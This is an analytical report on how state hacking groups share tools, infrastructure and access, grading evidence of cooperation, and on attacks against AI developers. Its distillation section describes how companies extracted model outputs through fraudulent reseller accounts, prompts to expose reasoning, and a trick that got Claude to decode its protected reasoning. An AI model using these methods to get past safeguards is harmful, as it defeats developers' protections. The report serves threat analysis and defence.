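ShadowPad is one tool that comes from a common source. Its code is not public, yet several groups with suspected links to China use it, according to *Follow the Smoke* by SentinelOne, an American security company. SentinelOne investigated intrusions against more than 70 victims around the world, including a firm that managed hardware logistics for SentinelOne's employees. SentinelOne had high confidence that the attackers were linked to China, but was still trying to work out which groups they were.

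The security company FireEye described this kind of sharing in 2013, after it found the same malware, pieces of code and digital certificates in 11 campaigns that had seemed unrelated. It suggested that the campaigns had a shared supplier, which it called a "digital quartermaster". The supplier could be part of the state, which would be evidence of central organisation, or a private developer with several government clients. Both would leave the same traces, and neither would require the groups to coordinate their targets.

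Suppliers also provide relay networks, which hackers use to hide where they are. These networks consist of hijacked devices, mostly home and small-office routers. An attacker's traffic passes through several of these devices and usually leaves from one in the victim's region, so it can look like a local connection.

*Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries, describes a major shift towards such networks. The NCSC believes that most China-linked hackers now use them and that several groups could be using the same one. In 2024 a network called Raptor Train infected more than 200,000 devices. The Chinese company Integrity Technology Group both ran the network and, according to the FBI, was responsible for intrusions by Flax Typhoon, another name for Earth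 Naga.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had reached similar conclusions in 2024. CyberScoop reported that Mandiant had found that contractors or other administrators in China ran the relay networks, and that several state-linked campaigns often used the same one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection*, this sharing makes it impossible to attribute an attack from its network infrastructure.

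An internet address is a poor basis for naming a group. Infrastructure can still lead investigators to its supplier, as it did with Integrity Technology Group. But two attacks on an AI developer through the same relay network would be poor evidence that the attackers were cooperating. Some of these networks even have legitimate customers.

### DanaBot's criminal and espionage versions

A criminal supplier can also build tools for spies. DanaBot's administrators rented out their malware, typically charging several thousand dollars a month for access to infected computers and supporting tools. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*, published in May 2025, DanaBot infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage.

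Prosecutors allege that the administrators ran a second version of the malware, which recorded everything that happened on a victim's computer and sent the data to a different server from the one used for fraud. Its alleged targets were diplomats, police and members of the military in North America and Europe.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the administrators sold the first version from 2018 until June 2020, and that the second appeared in January 2021. One defendant worked as an IT engineer for Gazprom, Russia's state-owned energy company, but this is a weak link to the state because Gazprom employs so many people. The second version also targeted computers in Russia and Belarus. That would be unusual for a gang that depended on sparing domestic victims, but a domestic security service might well want to watch diplomats and charities there.

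The security company CrowdStrike considers the espionage evidence that DanaBot's operators were acting for the Russian government, though it does not know how the stolen data was used. Risky Business' *Russia's Cybercriminals and Spies Are Officially in Cahoots* similarly argues that the separate infrastructure looks like continuing work to meet a state's requirements, whereas earlier contacts between Russian criminals and spies had seemed opportunistic and personal.

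A state customer seems likely, because the targets are typical of espionage and somebody maintained a separate system. But the indictment does not explain the relationship with the state, and no court has tested the charges. An AI developer that found DanaBot on its network would need to find out which version it was.

### Leaks and second-hand exploits

The best-known leak was of EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that the US National Security Agency developed for Microsoft Windows. It could spread from computer to computer without anyone clicking on a link. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not yet installed it.

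In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June NotPetya, which both governments blamed on the GRU, used the same exploit. That attack began in Ukraine and destroyed data at companies around the world. North Korean and Russian hackers had thus used the same American exploit within weeks of each other, and they did not need to cooperate to do so because anyone could download it.

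Analysts should check when a tool became public, because anyone can use it after that date. If two groups used the same tool before then, that is stronger evidence of a link between them, but a victim can copy a tool from an attack. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used a variant of an NSA tool at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked it, and thought the group might have rebuilt it from captured traffic.

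The iPhone exploit kit Coruna seems to have spread without such a public leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five complete chains, which worked on phones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google saw three successive users during 2025:

- In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it in a highly targeted operation.
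- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group, UNC6353, put it on compromised Ukrainian websites.
- At the end of the year, UNC6691, a group operating from China for profit, put it on fake financial websites to steal from cryptocurrency wallets.

Google does not know how the kit passed between them, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

Coruna's origin is somewhat clearer. In Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), Rocky Cole of the security company iVerify describes it as "very likely" a US government tool that took millions of dollars to develop. Two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, told TechCrunch that the company's Trenchant division had built at least part of it.

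Kaspersky's *Coruna* connects the kit to Operation Triangulation, an earlier spying campaign that the Russian security company discovered on phones using its office Wi-Fi. One of Coruna's exploits was an updated version of an exploit from that campaign, and it shared source code with four others in the kit. This is good evidence that the same developers wrote the exploits, but it does not identify who carried out Operation Triangulation or connect them to Coruna's later users.

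Coruna may have leaked through a theft from an American contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Peter Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government among its customers. TechCrunch mentioned the case of a former L3Harris executive who sold exploits to a Russian company, but the blog Pixel Envy noted that it remained unclear how Coruna had leaked. Prosecutors did not mention Coruna when they announced Williams's sentence.

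Google found that DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits, spread in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces its use from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Its users included UNC6353, which had already used Coruna, and customers of the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense.

The three groups that Google examined used the same exploits but installed different spyware. They also had different versions of the loader, the code that chooses an exploit to suit the victim's phone. The loader used against Saudi targets made mistakes in this choice that the one from PARS Defense did not. UNC6353's version did not support iOS 18.7, although the other two had supported it earlier. Close partners would probably have shared these improvements, so it is more likely that the groups acquired the exploits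 separately.

Second-hand exploits, like purchased access, can make attackers more dangerous than their RAND class implies. A criminal gang with Coruna could attack an AI developer's staff with tools that cost millions to build.

### Grading an overlap

To judge what it means when two hacking groups share a tool or access, an analyst needs to know whether other groups could also have had it, whether one group did something for the other, and whether a leak or hijacking could explain the overlap.

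| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Weak | The groups share a tool, relay network or victim, but there is no sign that one acted for the other |
| Moderate | One group appears to have installed or operated the other's malware, but the malware is not exclusive to that group, or hijacking remains a serious possibility |
| Strong | One group's exclusive tool repeatedly installed or operated the other's exclusive tool, and investigators have good reasons to think hijacking unlikely |

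This grade covers only coordination between groups. The analyst has to establish separately which state, if any, each group works for.

The Premier Pass cases are moderate evidence that Earth Estries shared access with Earth Naga. Earth Estries appears to have delivered another group's malware to two victims, and Trend Micro found no sign of hijacking. But many groups use that malware, ShadowPad, so the link to Earth Naga depends largely on the server that controlled it, and Chinese groups often share infrastructure. If investigators found a backdoor that only Earth Naga used, the evidence would be strong.

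The Coruna kit gets a weak grade as evidence of cooperation, even though a suspected Russian espionage group and criminals operating from China used it within months of each other. Google did not report that either group did anything for the other, and they attacked different people for different purposes. Proof that both bought the kit from the same broker would not raise the grade, because each would have dealt only with the broker.

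## Evidence of two states operating together

The best-documented case of two governments attacking a target together is the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant, which journalists and most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel. In the cases of shared tools and access described earlier, the groups belonged to one state or may never have dealt with each other.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's underground plant at Natanz. A Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010. The malware searched for a specific arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers, changed the speed of the centrifuges they ran, and replayed normal readings to the operators while the machines wore out. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may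 have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

Neither government has officially admitted to the attack. Much of what the public knows comes from David Sanger of *The New York Times*, who reported in 2012 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Israel's Unit 8200 had developed the malware together, in a programme begun under President George W. Bush. Sanger wrote that the Americans wanted Unit 8200's technical skill and its intelligence about Natanz, and hoped that involving Israel would dissuade it from bombing the plant.

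The two countries had cooperated on intelligence for decades, though they had no mutual defence treaty. They agreed on the target, and each had something to contribute. They also wanted the same result, so a single success would benefit both. Two states that set out to copy an AI model would also have to agree on who gets it.

Even this partnership had problems. Sanger reported that after Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz and became public, some American officials blamed the spread on a change the Israelis had made to the code.

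A third country, the Netherlands, may have helped. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence, at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, had recruited an engineer who helped get the malware into the plant. Modderkolk later reported that politicians in The Hague had known nothing about the sabotage, so whether the Netherlands was a knowing partner depends on which Dutch officials knew about it.

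*Alliances of convenience*, by Gen Digital, the security company that owns Norton and Avast, counts Stuxnet among only a handful of confirmed joint cases. It also names Regin, a spying tool that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, reportedly developed together. Both cases involve the United States and a close ally. On this evidence, Chinese AI developers have better-documented grounds to fear a joint operation than American developers do.

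### American intelligence on the four adversaries

Western concern about joint hacking centres on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose military ties have grown. *CRINK Security Ties*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted 61 exercises involving at least two of the four between 2003 and 2021, an average of 3.2 a year, and 35 from January 2022 to August 2025, or 9.5 a year. They also trade sensitive technology. Russia builds attack drones to Iranian designs and has reportedly helped China make its next nuclear submarine quieter.

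American intelligence agencies have become more cautious about the significance of cooperation between authoritarian states. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that their 2025 annual threat assessment gave this cooperation new prominence. At the time, the agencies believed that it was growing faster and that Russia had offered Iran help with its cyber capabilities in return for military supplies.

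A year later, ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the agencies, judged that the term "adversary alignment" overstated how closely the four countries cooperated. It described their relationships as limited and mostly between two countries at a time. It expected them to look for further opportunities to cooperate, but thought diverging interests and fear of confronting the United States directly would limit how far they went.

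Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran had expected support from the other three during the 12-day war of 2025 and again during the 2026 war. She described the support it received as "very limited to non-existent" (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

An article in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's attention to the four states, but said it underestimated them and hedged on specific cyber operations under way. The agencies may well know of joint operations that they cannot disclose. Still, they could have warned of joint hacking in general terms, and instead described the cyber threat from each state separately.

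### Russia and North Korea

The case that any two of the four states hack jointly is strongest for Russia and North Korea. In June 2024 they signed a treaty that commits each to help the other if it is attacked, and North Korea then sent more than 11,000 soldiers to fight for Russia. Pia Hüsch and Joseph Jarnecki point out in 38 North's *DPRK and Russian Collaboration in Cyberspace* that the treaty also has provisions on information technology and information security. They find the public evidence of cooperation in hacking much patchier than the evidence on troops and weapons.

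Some of the evidence concerns ransomware. Microsoft saw Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean state group, become an affiliate of the Russian gang Qilin, and Symantec linked North Korea's Lazarus group to Medusa, another gang that probably operates from Russia. The security company Bitdefender linked the Qilin partnership to a surge of attacks on South Korea in late 2025. 38 North calls these dealings "tacit, if not active cooperation" because Russia gives the gangs a safe haven.

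But an affiliate is a kind of customer, renting ransomware from a gang. The Russian state would be a partner only if its officials knew who the affiliate was and supported the arrangement. If the government merely tolerates the gangs, it may not ask who their affiliates are.

The other piece of evidence is a server used by Gamaredon, the FSB group that had opened Ukrainian networks to Turla. On 24 July 2025, a Gen Digital system that tracks Gamaredon blocked the server's internet address, which the group was using to control its malware. Four days later, the company found the same server distributing InvisibleFerret, malware associated with Lazarus. The file path matched one that Lazarus had used in a campaign of fake job interviews aimed at software developers.

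Gen Digital was moderately confident that the groups were collaborating. It acknowledged that the address might belong to a proxy or VPN service, and it could not tell whether Lazarus had used a server that Gamaredon controlled. If confirmed, this would be the first known case of Russian and North Korean hackers working together. 38 North noted in March 2026 that no other security company had publicly validated the finding.

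The address also has an ordinary explanation. IPinfo, which maps internet addresses to their owners, lists the address's block under RouterHosting, a commercial hosting company. Records at CESNET, the Czech academic network, show that an address two numbers away had a hostname belonging to Cloudzy, which rents out servers.

Halcyon, an American security company, linked Cloudzy's servers to more than two dozen hacking groups and criminal gangs. KSL's *Cloud company assisted 17 different government hacking groups, US researchers say* reports that the state-sponsored groups included Russian and North Korean ones, and that Cloudzy's chief executive disputed Halcyon's findings. If the server shared by Gamaredon and Lazarus came from Cloudzy, the two groups may simply have been customers of the same company. A rented address can also pass from one customer to the next within days.

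This explanation is an inference from neighbouring addresses and does not disprove collaboration, but it makes "moderate confidence" look too high. Two groups using one server four days apart, with no sign that either did anything for the other, is weak evidence. The case for collaboration would be much stronger if Gamaredon's malware had installed InvisibleFerret on a victim's computer, or if both groups had logged in to administer the server during the same period.

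North Korea also spies on Russia, even though it helps Russia on the battlefield. Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord (2026), in *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, report that a North Korean group sent Russia's foreign ministry malicious files with Russian names that translate as "invitation". They suggest that North Korea may have wanted an advantage in coming negotiations. They also report that North Korea flew reconnaissance drones in Ukraine while its hackers were running campaigns there, which suggests some exchange of military intelligence with Russia.

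### Russia and Iran

During the war of 2026, claims spread that Russian and Iranian hackers had formed a coalition. Nikita Shah and Justin Sherman's *Understanding Russia-Iran Collaboration in Cyberspace* (CSIS, 2026) found very little evidence for these claims and traced them to an unverified Ukrainian intelligence assessment. The assessment described contacts on Telegram between Russian groups, including NoName057(16), and the Iranian group Handala Hack. The groups had simultaneously published information about attacks on Israeli energy facilities. Iranian hacktivists had also supposedly used a hosting company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk.

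Shah and Sherman object to treating such contacts as cooperation between states. Hacktivists and criminals can coordinate without orders, even when one of them has links to an intelligence agency. Russian criminals might attack Iran's enemies for money, with hardly anyone in government aware of it. No public evidence corroborates close cooperation between the two countries' military hacking units, which would almost certainly need high-level approval. The use of Russian servers also doesn't establish that anyone in Russia agreed to help, since hackers can take over infrastructure as well as rent it.

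Calling these groups hacktivists may understate the states' role. Analysts think Handala is a front for Iran's intelligence ministry, and American prosecutors allege that the Russian government backed NoName057(16). If both governments knew the groups were in contact and each contributed something, this would be a joint operation, though probably a crude one. But one group can announce the same target as another just because it follows the other's channel.

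Russia and Iran's formal ties are mostly about controlling people at home. The two countries signed an agreement on cyber and information security in 2021, which Shah and Sherman describe as largely defensive and focused on threats to the regimes' control. Russian companies supplied Iran with surveillance and censorship software in 2022 and 2023, and a 2025 treaty covered state control of the internet. Iranian companies linked to the intelligence ministry have also attended Russian hacking competitions, where they could have made more useful contacts.

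Shah and Sherman write that Russia gave Iran military intelligence that purportedly helped it target American soldiers. If so, Gabbard's description, "non-existent", is too strong. An intelligence service can share satellite images without revealing how its hackers get into networks, so this kind of help does not require much trust.

### The Turla takeover

Iran has good reason to keep its hackers' work away from the Russians. The FSB's Turla group once broke into an Iranian espionage group's systems and used them for its own spying. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, working with the NSA, set out the evidence in NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019). According to the two agencies, Turla did several things:

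- It planted malware on the Iranians' own operational systems. From there it copied files, lists of current victims, login details and records of what the Iranian hackers had typed.
- It acquired two Iranian tools, Neuron and Nautilus, with the cryptographic keys needed to control them. It tested them on networks where it already had its own Snake malware, then installed them on further victims.
- It scanned for backdoors that the Iranians had left on other people's servers, and used some of them to get in. The scans covered at least 35 countries, and one recovered log listed more than 3,500 addresses.
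- It logged in to control panels for Poison Frog, another Iranian tool, and ordered infected computers to download Turla's malware.

The agencies concluded that the people behind Neuron and Nautilus almost certainly neither knew of Turla's use of their tools nor took part in it. Turla's scanning for compromised servers is good evidence for this, because a partner could have given it a list.

Symantec had already seen part of the takeover inside one Middle Eastern network and described it in *Waterbug* (2019), a report titled with the company's name for Turla. The Iranian group, which Symantec calls Crambus, had been in the network since at least November 2017. On 11 January 2018, a Turla tool appeared on one computer. The next day, that computer downloaded a password-stealing program from a server that Crambus controlled. The program was a heavily modified version of a public tool, and Symantec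 believed that only Turla used this version.

An Iranian server had thus delivered a Russian tool. Symantec thought a hostile takeover far more likely than collaboration, of which it found no further evidence. An investigator could still easily have taken the delivery as a sign that one state had given the other access.

Symantec could not determine why Turla used Crambus's servers. Turla may have needed a way into the network, or it may have wanted to confuse investigators. A planned false flag would make little sense, because Turla entered two other computers in the same network on 12 January using its own tools, with no sign of Crambus's servers.

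Turla also gained access through hacking operations other than the Iranian one. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reported that Turla had used tools and infrastructure from at least six other groups in seven years, and had looked for where other hackers stored stolen data so it could take the data too.

Shah and Sherman think this history may make Russia and Iran unwilling to share their most sophisticated capabilities, because either could use what it received against the other. The two governments still signed their 2021 agreement two years after the takeover became public. Such mistrust probably discourages them from sharing attack tools and access more than it discourages diplomacy.

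### China and its partners

China and Russia have the closest military partnership of the four, and exercises involving only these two make up 83 per cent of those CSIS counted. In 2015 they also signed an information security agreement in which each promised not to carry out cyberattacks on the other.

Chinese hackers have nonetheless kept spying on Russia. *Twisted Panda* (2022), by the security company Check Point, describes emails that a Chinese group sent to Russian defence research institutes a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. The bait was a supposed list of the institutes' employees under American sanctions. Symantec reported in October 2025 that another Chinese group, Jewelbug, had spent the first five months of that year inside a Russian IT provider's network. The group had reached systems for storing and building software, which it might have used to attack the provider's customers.

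In June 2025 *The New York Times* published details of a leaked planning document from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that called China "the enemy" and described Chinese attempts to recruit Russian officials and scientists. Western intelligence agencies that examined the document for the newspaper judged it authentic. Public evidence of Russian hackers breaking into Chinese networks is scarcer.

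A state can spy on a partner and still join it in an operation against somebody else. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the NSA gave Israel raw intercepts while American officials worried about Israeli spying on the United States. But the United States and Israel were used to sharing intelligence, and no comparable record of cooperation in hacking has become public for China and Russia.

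China's hacking ties with Iran and North Korea are even weaker. Lee and colleagues report that North Korean units often use internet infrastructure in China or Russia, but those governments may merely tolerate this. In 2025 the US State Department accused a Chinese satellite company of supporting attacks by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen. Other reports said the company had supplied the Houthis with images for targeting ships. Iran and North Korea have traded missiles since the 1980s, but their hackers are not known to have cooperated.

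### Rating the pairs

The table grades the public evidence for each kind of cooperation. "None" means that no public case supports it.

| Pair | Formal agreement | Intelligence sharing | Hacking tools | Access to networks | Joint hacking operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Israel, for comparison | Many agreements, no mutual defence treaty | Strong | Strong: Stuxnet | Moderate: help with getting Stuxnet into Natanz | Strong: Stuxnet |
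| Russia and North Korea | Mutual defence treaty, 2024 | Moderate, on the war in Ukraine | Weak: ransomware from Russian gangs | None | Weak: one shared server |
| Russia and Iran | Cyber agreement, 2021; partnership treaty, 2025 | Moderate, on military targets | None for attack tools; Russian firms supplied surveillance software | None: Turla took it without consent | Weak: contacts between hacktivists |
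| China and Russia | Information security agreement, 2015 | Weak: Chinese officers toured the front in Ukraine | None | None | None |
| China and North Korea | Mutual defence treaty | None | None | None | None |
| China and Iran | 25-year cooperation agreement, 2021 | Weak: alleged satellite images for the Houthis | None | None | None |
| Iran and North Korea | No mutual defence treaty | None | None | None | None |

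In the table, a mutual defence treaty is a poor guide to whether two states have operated together. The pair with the best-documented joint operation has no such treaty, while China and North Korea have had one for decades and have no known joint operation.

The lack of known cases behind the gaps in the table is better evidence against shared access than against shared intelligence or tools. When one group lets another into a network, both leave traces on the victim's computers. Security companies have caught groups of the same state doing this, and they would have a fair chance of catching two states as well. They would have almost no chance of noticing a meeting at which one intelligence service gave another a list of software flaws.

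### Parallel action without an agreement

Two states can also attack the same target at the same time without communicating. Sometimes this is tacit coordination, but more often both are probably responding to the same events.

Timing is the weakest evidence that two states are working together, because a crisis that prompts one group to attack will prompt others too. Lee and colleagues found that state-aligned hacking increasingly follows geopolitical events, and Cisco Talos reported that Iranian hacktivist operations rose by 60 per cent in response to such events, particularly the war between Israel and Hamas. There is no reason to think that the direct flights between Moscow and Pyongyang had anything to do with the server, though Gen Digital remarked that they were announced the day before its discovery.

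Attacks by two states will also often overlap by chance. If each state attacks an AI developer in five weeks of the year, chosen independently and at random, the probability that they share at least one week is 1 − C(47,5)/C(52,5), or about 41 per cent, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* weeks from *n*. The probability is higher if both prefer the weeks around the release of a new model.

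Valuable targets attract several intruders even when the intruders aren't working together. In 2015 Kaspersky described a computer at a research institute in the Middle East, which it called the "Magnet of Threats". At least six advanced groups had infected it, including groups that researchers link to the United States, Russia and France. In 2016 CrowdStrike found two Russian groups in the network of America's Democratic National Committee. The groups had separately stolen the same passwords, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that either knew of the other. Since even two services of one state can duplicate each other's work, the presence of two states' services in an AI developer's network does not by itself show that they are cooperating.

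A newly published software flaw can have the same effect as a leaked tool. ESET's *APT活動レポート*, the Japanese edition of its activity report for April to September 2025, covers several groups that exploited the same flaw in the email program Roundcube.

Attacks before publication are again more revealing. In March 2021 ESET reported that several groups, most of them linked to China, had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers shortly before Microsoft released a fix. The groups could not have learned of the flaws from the fix, so either the details reached more than one group beforehand or each group found the flaws independently. ESET could not say how the groups learned of them. A common supplier or a leak would explain it as well as an agreement would.

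To show tacit coordination, an analyst would need evidence that one group reacted to something it could have learned only by watching the other. For example, coincidence would be hard to believe if a Russian group repeatedly attacked an AI developer within hours of a Chinese intrusion that nobody had made public, but did not do so when the developer was busy with other emergencies. It would also be evidence if one group kept leaving a network whenever the other arrived, at several victims and with no sign that defenders had driven it out. The Turla takeover meets this standard on one side only, because Turla adapted to the Iranian operation while the Iranians apparently did not know that Turla was there.

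Proving that two states agreed to work together requires evidence that both knew about the cooperation. Messages between their officers, a payment, or testimony from a participant would provide it. On a victim's network, the best evidence would be something that one state had to give the other deliberately, such as a new password for a backdoor that only the first state's hackers controlled. Investigators would still have to rule out theft, since Turla also had valid keys to the Iranian tools it stole.

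## What has been done to AI developers so far

As of 5 December 2026, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier AI model. Chinese companies have used distillation to copy models' abilities on a huge scale, and employees, contractors and criminals have taken other things. The table sorts the main public cases by what the attackers got.

| What the attackers got | Case | Who was behind it |
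|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No confirmed theft by a state | – |
| Models' answers, in bulk | Distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024 | Chinese AI companies, according to Anthropic and US agencies |
| Designs and software | Google's AI chips and data centres, 2022–23 | An employee with ties to two Chinese companies |
| Internal code | OpenAI's code repository, 2026 | Security researchers, who reported the flaws |
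| Use of a restricted model | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractors at data-labelling firms |
| Data held by suppliers | Mixpanel, 2025; Mercor, 2026 | Criminals, as far as anyone knows |
| A brief foothold in a build system | OpenAI, through the software component Axios, 2026 | Suspected North Korean hackers |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Malicious emails to OpenAI's staff, 2024 | A suspected Chinese group |

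### Model weights

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, had posed as a ChatGPT user seeking help and emailed malware to OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI, its defences kept the emails out of company mailboxes. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence analysts wrote that they had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly, though they could report only what Google had seen.

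The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may never notice the theft, or may notice and not disclose it. In early 2023 an intruder read discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal staff forum. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because its executives thought the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later.

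Weights have also leaked without any state's help. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, where any intelligence service could download them.

### How the distillation campaigns work

In September 2026, American agencies accused six China-based companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests. The agencies considered distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

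The companies get round American developers' geographic restrictions by going through resellers known as "transfer stations". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the methods in detail. A typical campaign goes roughly like this:

1. A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. It may also use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model.
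2. The AI company sends its questions through these accounts, which seem to belong to users in permitted countries.
3. It adds instructions that make the model write out its reasoning, because the reasoning teaches a student model more than a bare answer does.
4. It cleans the collected text and trains its own model on it.
5. When the developer bans the accounts, the company moves its traffic to others.

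Developers try to protect their models' reasoning. Anthropic, for example, returns a coded reference in place of Claude's raw thoughts, but Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Some resellers also record their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own.

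Anthropic published figures for five companies. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
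| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model.

Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. As with the relay networks that Chinese hacking groups share, this overlap shows that the companies had a common supplier, but not that they planned their campaigns together.

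### How much the companies gained

The number of exchanges overstates how much training data the companies collected. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as its Kimi model's. Anthropic knows only that Moonshot saved some of those answers. Z.AI used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean text it had already harvested. Alibaba also had Claude help build its research infrastructure. That may speed up a competitor's work, but it is closer to unauthorised use of Claude than to copying it.

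The accused have disputed parts of this story. In April 2026, Beijing called a similar White House accusation groundless. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text.

The American agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. If so, most of their list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek built the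 original versions, which made the company famous.

They also name gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights and lets others build on it. These errors are a reason to be careful with the details of the accusation, but they do not refute it, and Anthropic's own records support it for later models.

Outside experts have questioned how much distillation helps. In its first accusations, in February 2026, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that so few could have made much difference. DeepSeek's July campaign was about 80 times as large, so this objection is now much weaker.

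Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected text contains little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it did not test the Chinese companies' models. However, it built its defences around the same kind of experiment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary, says that Anthropic trained base models on transcripts of Claude's work and measured how much they improved. With the defences in place, the models improved clearly less on coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed.

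Distillation therefore probably saves a capable company a good deal of time and money. The company must still build a strong base model and pay for the chips to train it, and it can distil only models it can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

Stronger safeguards can also lead attackers to switch targets or methods. Z.AI first tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warned in its August risk report that closing off distillation makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

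The campaigns also indicate that Alibaba and DeepSeek probably did not have the weights of Claude Opus in the summer of 2026. A company with the weights could have queried its own copy as often as it liked and would not have needed thousands of fraudulent accounts. This does not rule out theft by the state, because a Chinese intelligence service might have had the weights without sharing them with any company.

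### What the Chinese government's awareness amounts to

The agencies wrote that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies used the word in this sense, they were not certain that the government even knew.

A government that knows about a company's conduct and does nothing is only tolerating it, so its knowledge alone does not make the campaigns proxy operations. The companies also had an obvious commercial reason to act on their own.

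China subsidises its AI industry, but this is a weak basis for saying that it pays for distillation, because the same reasoning would make almost anything a subsidised company did a state operation. A stronger case would need state support for the campaigns themselves, such as money for fraudulent accounts, official protection for the resellers, or an agreement to share the results with a ministry.

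Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that the Chinese government did not closely control the distillation campaigns. Moonshot forwarded customer requests to Claude, including some from a user who was probably affiliated with China's military. This user had uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including cameras outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau, and it also exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. An official supervising these campaigns would hardly have wanted such material to reach an American company. However, the government could have known about the distillation without knowing that customer requests were being forwarded.

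On the public evidence, the campaigns are commercial copying that the Chinese government probably tolerates. An analyst who instead counted them as proxy operations would have to estimate that such operations against AI developers already happen almost every day.

### Employees and contractors

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered this only after Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

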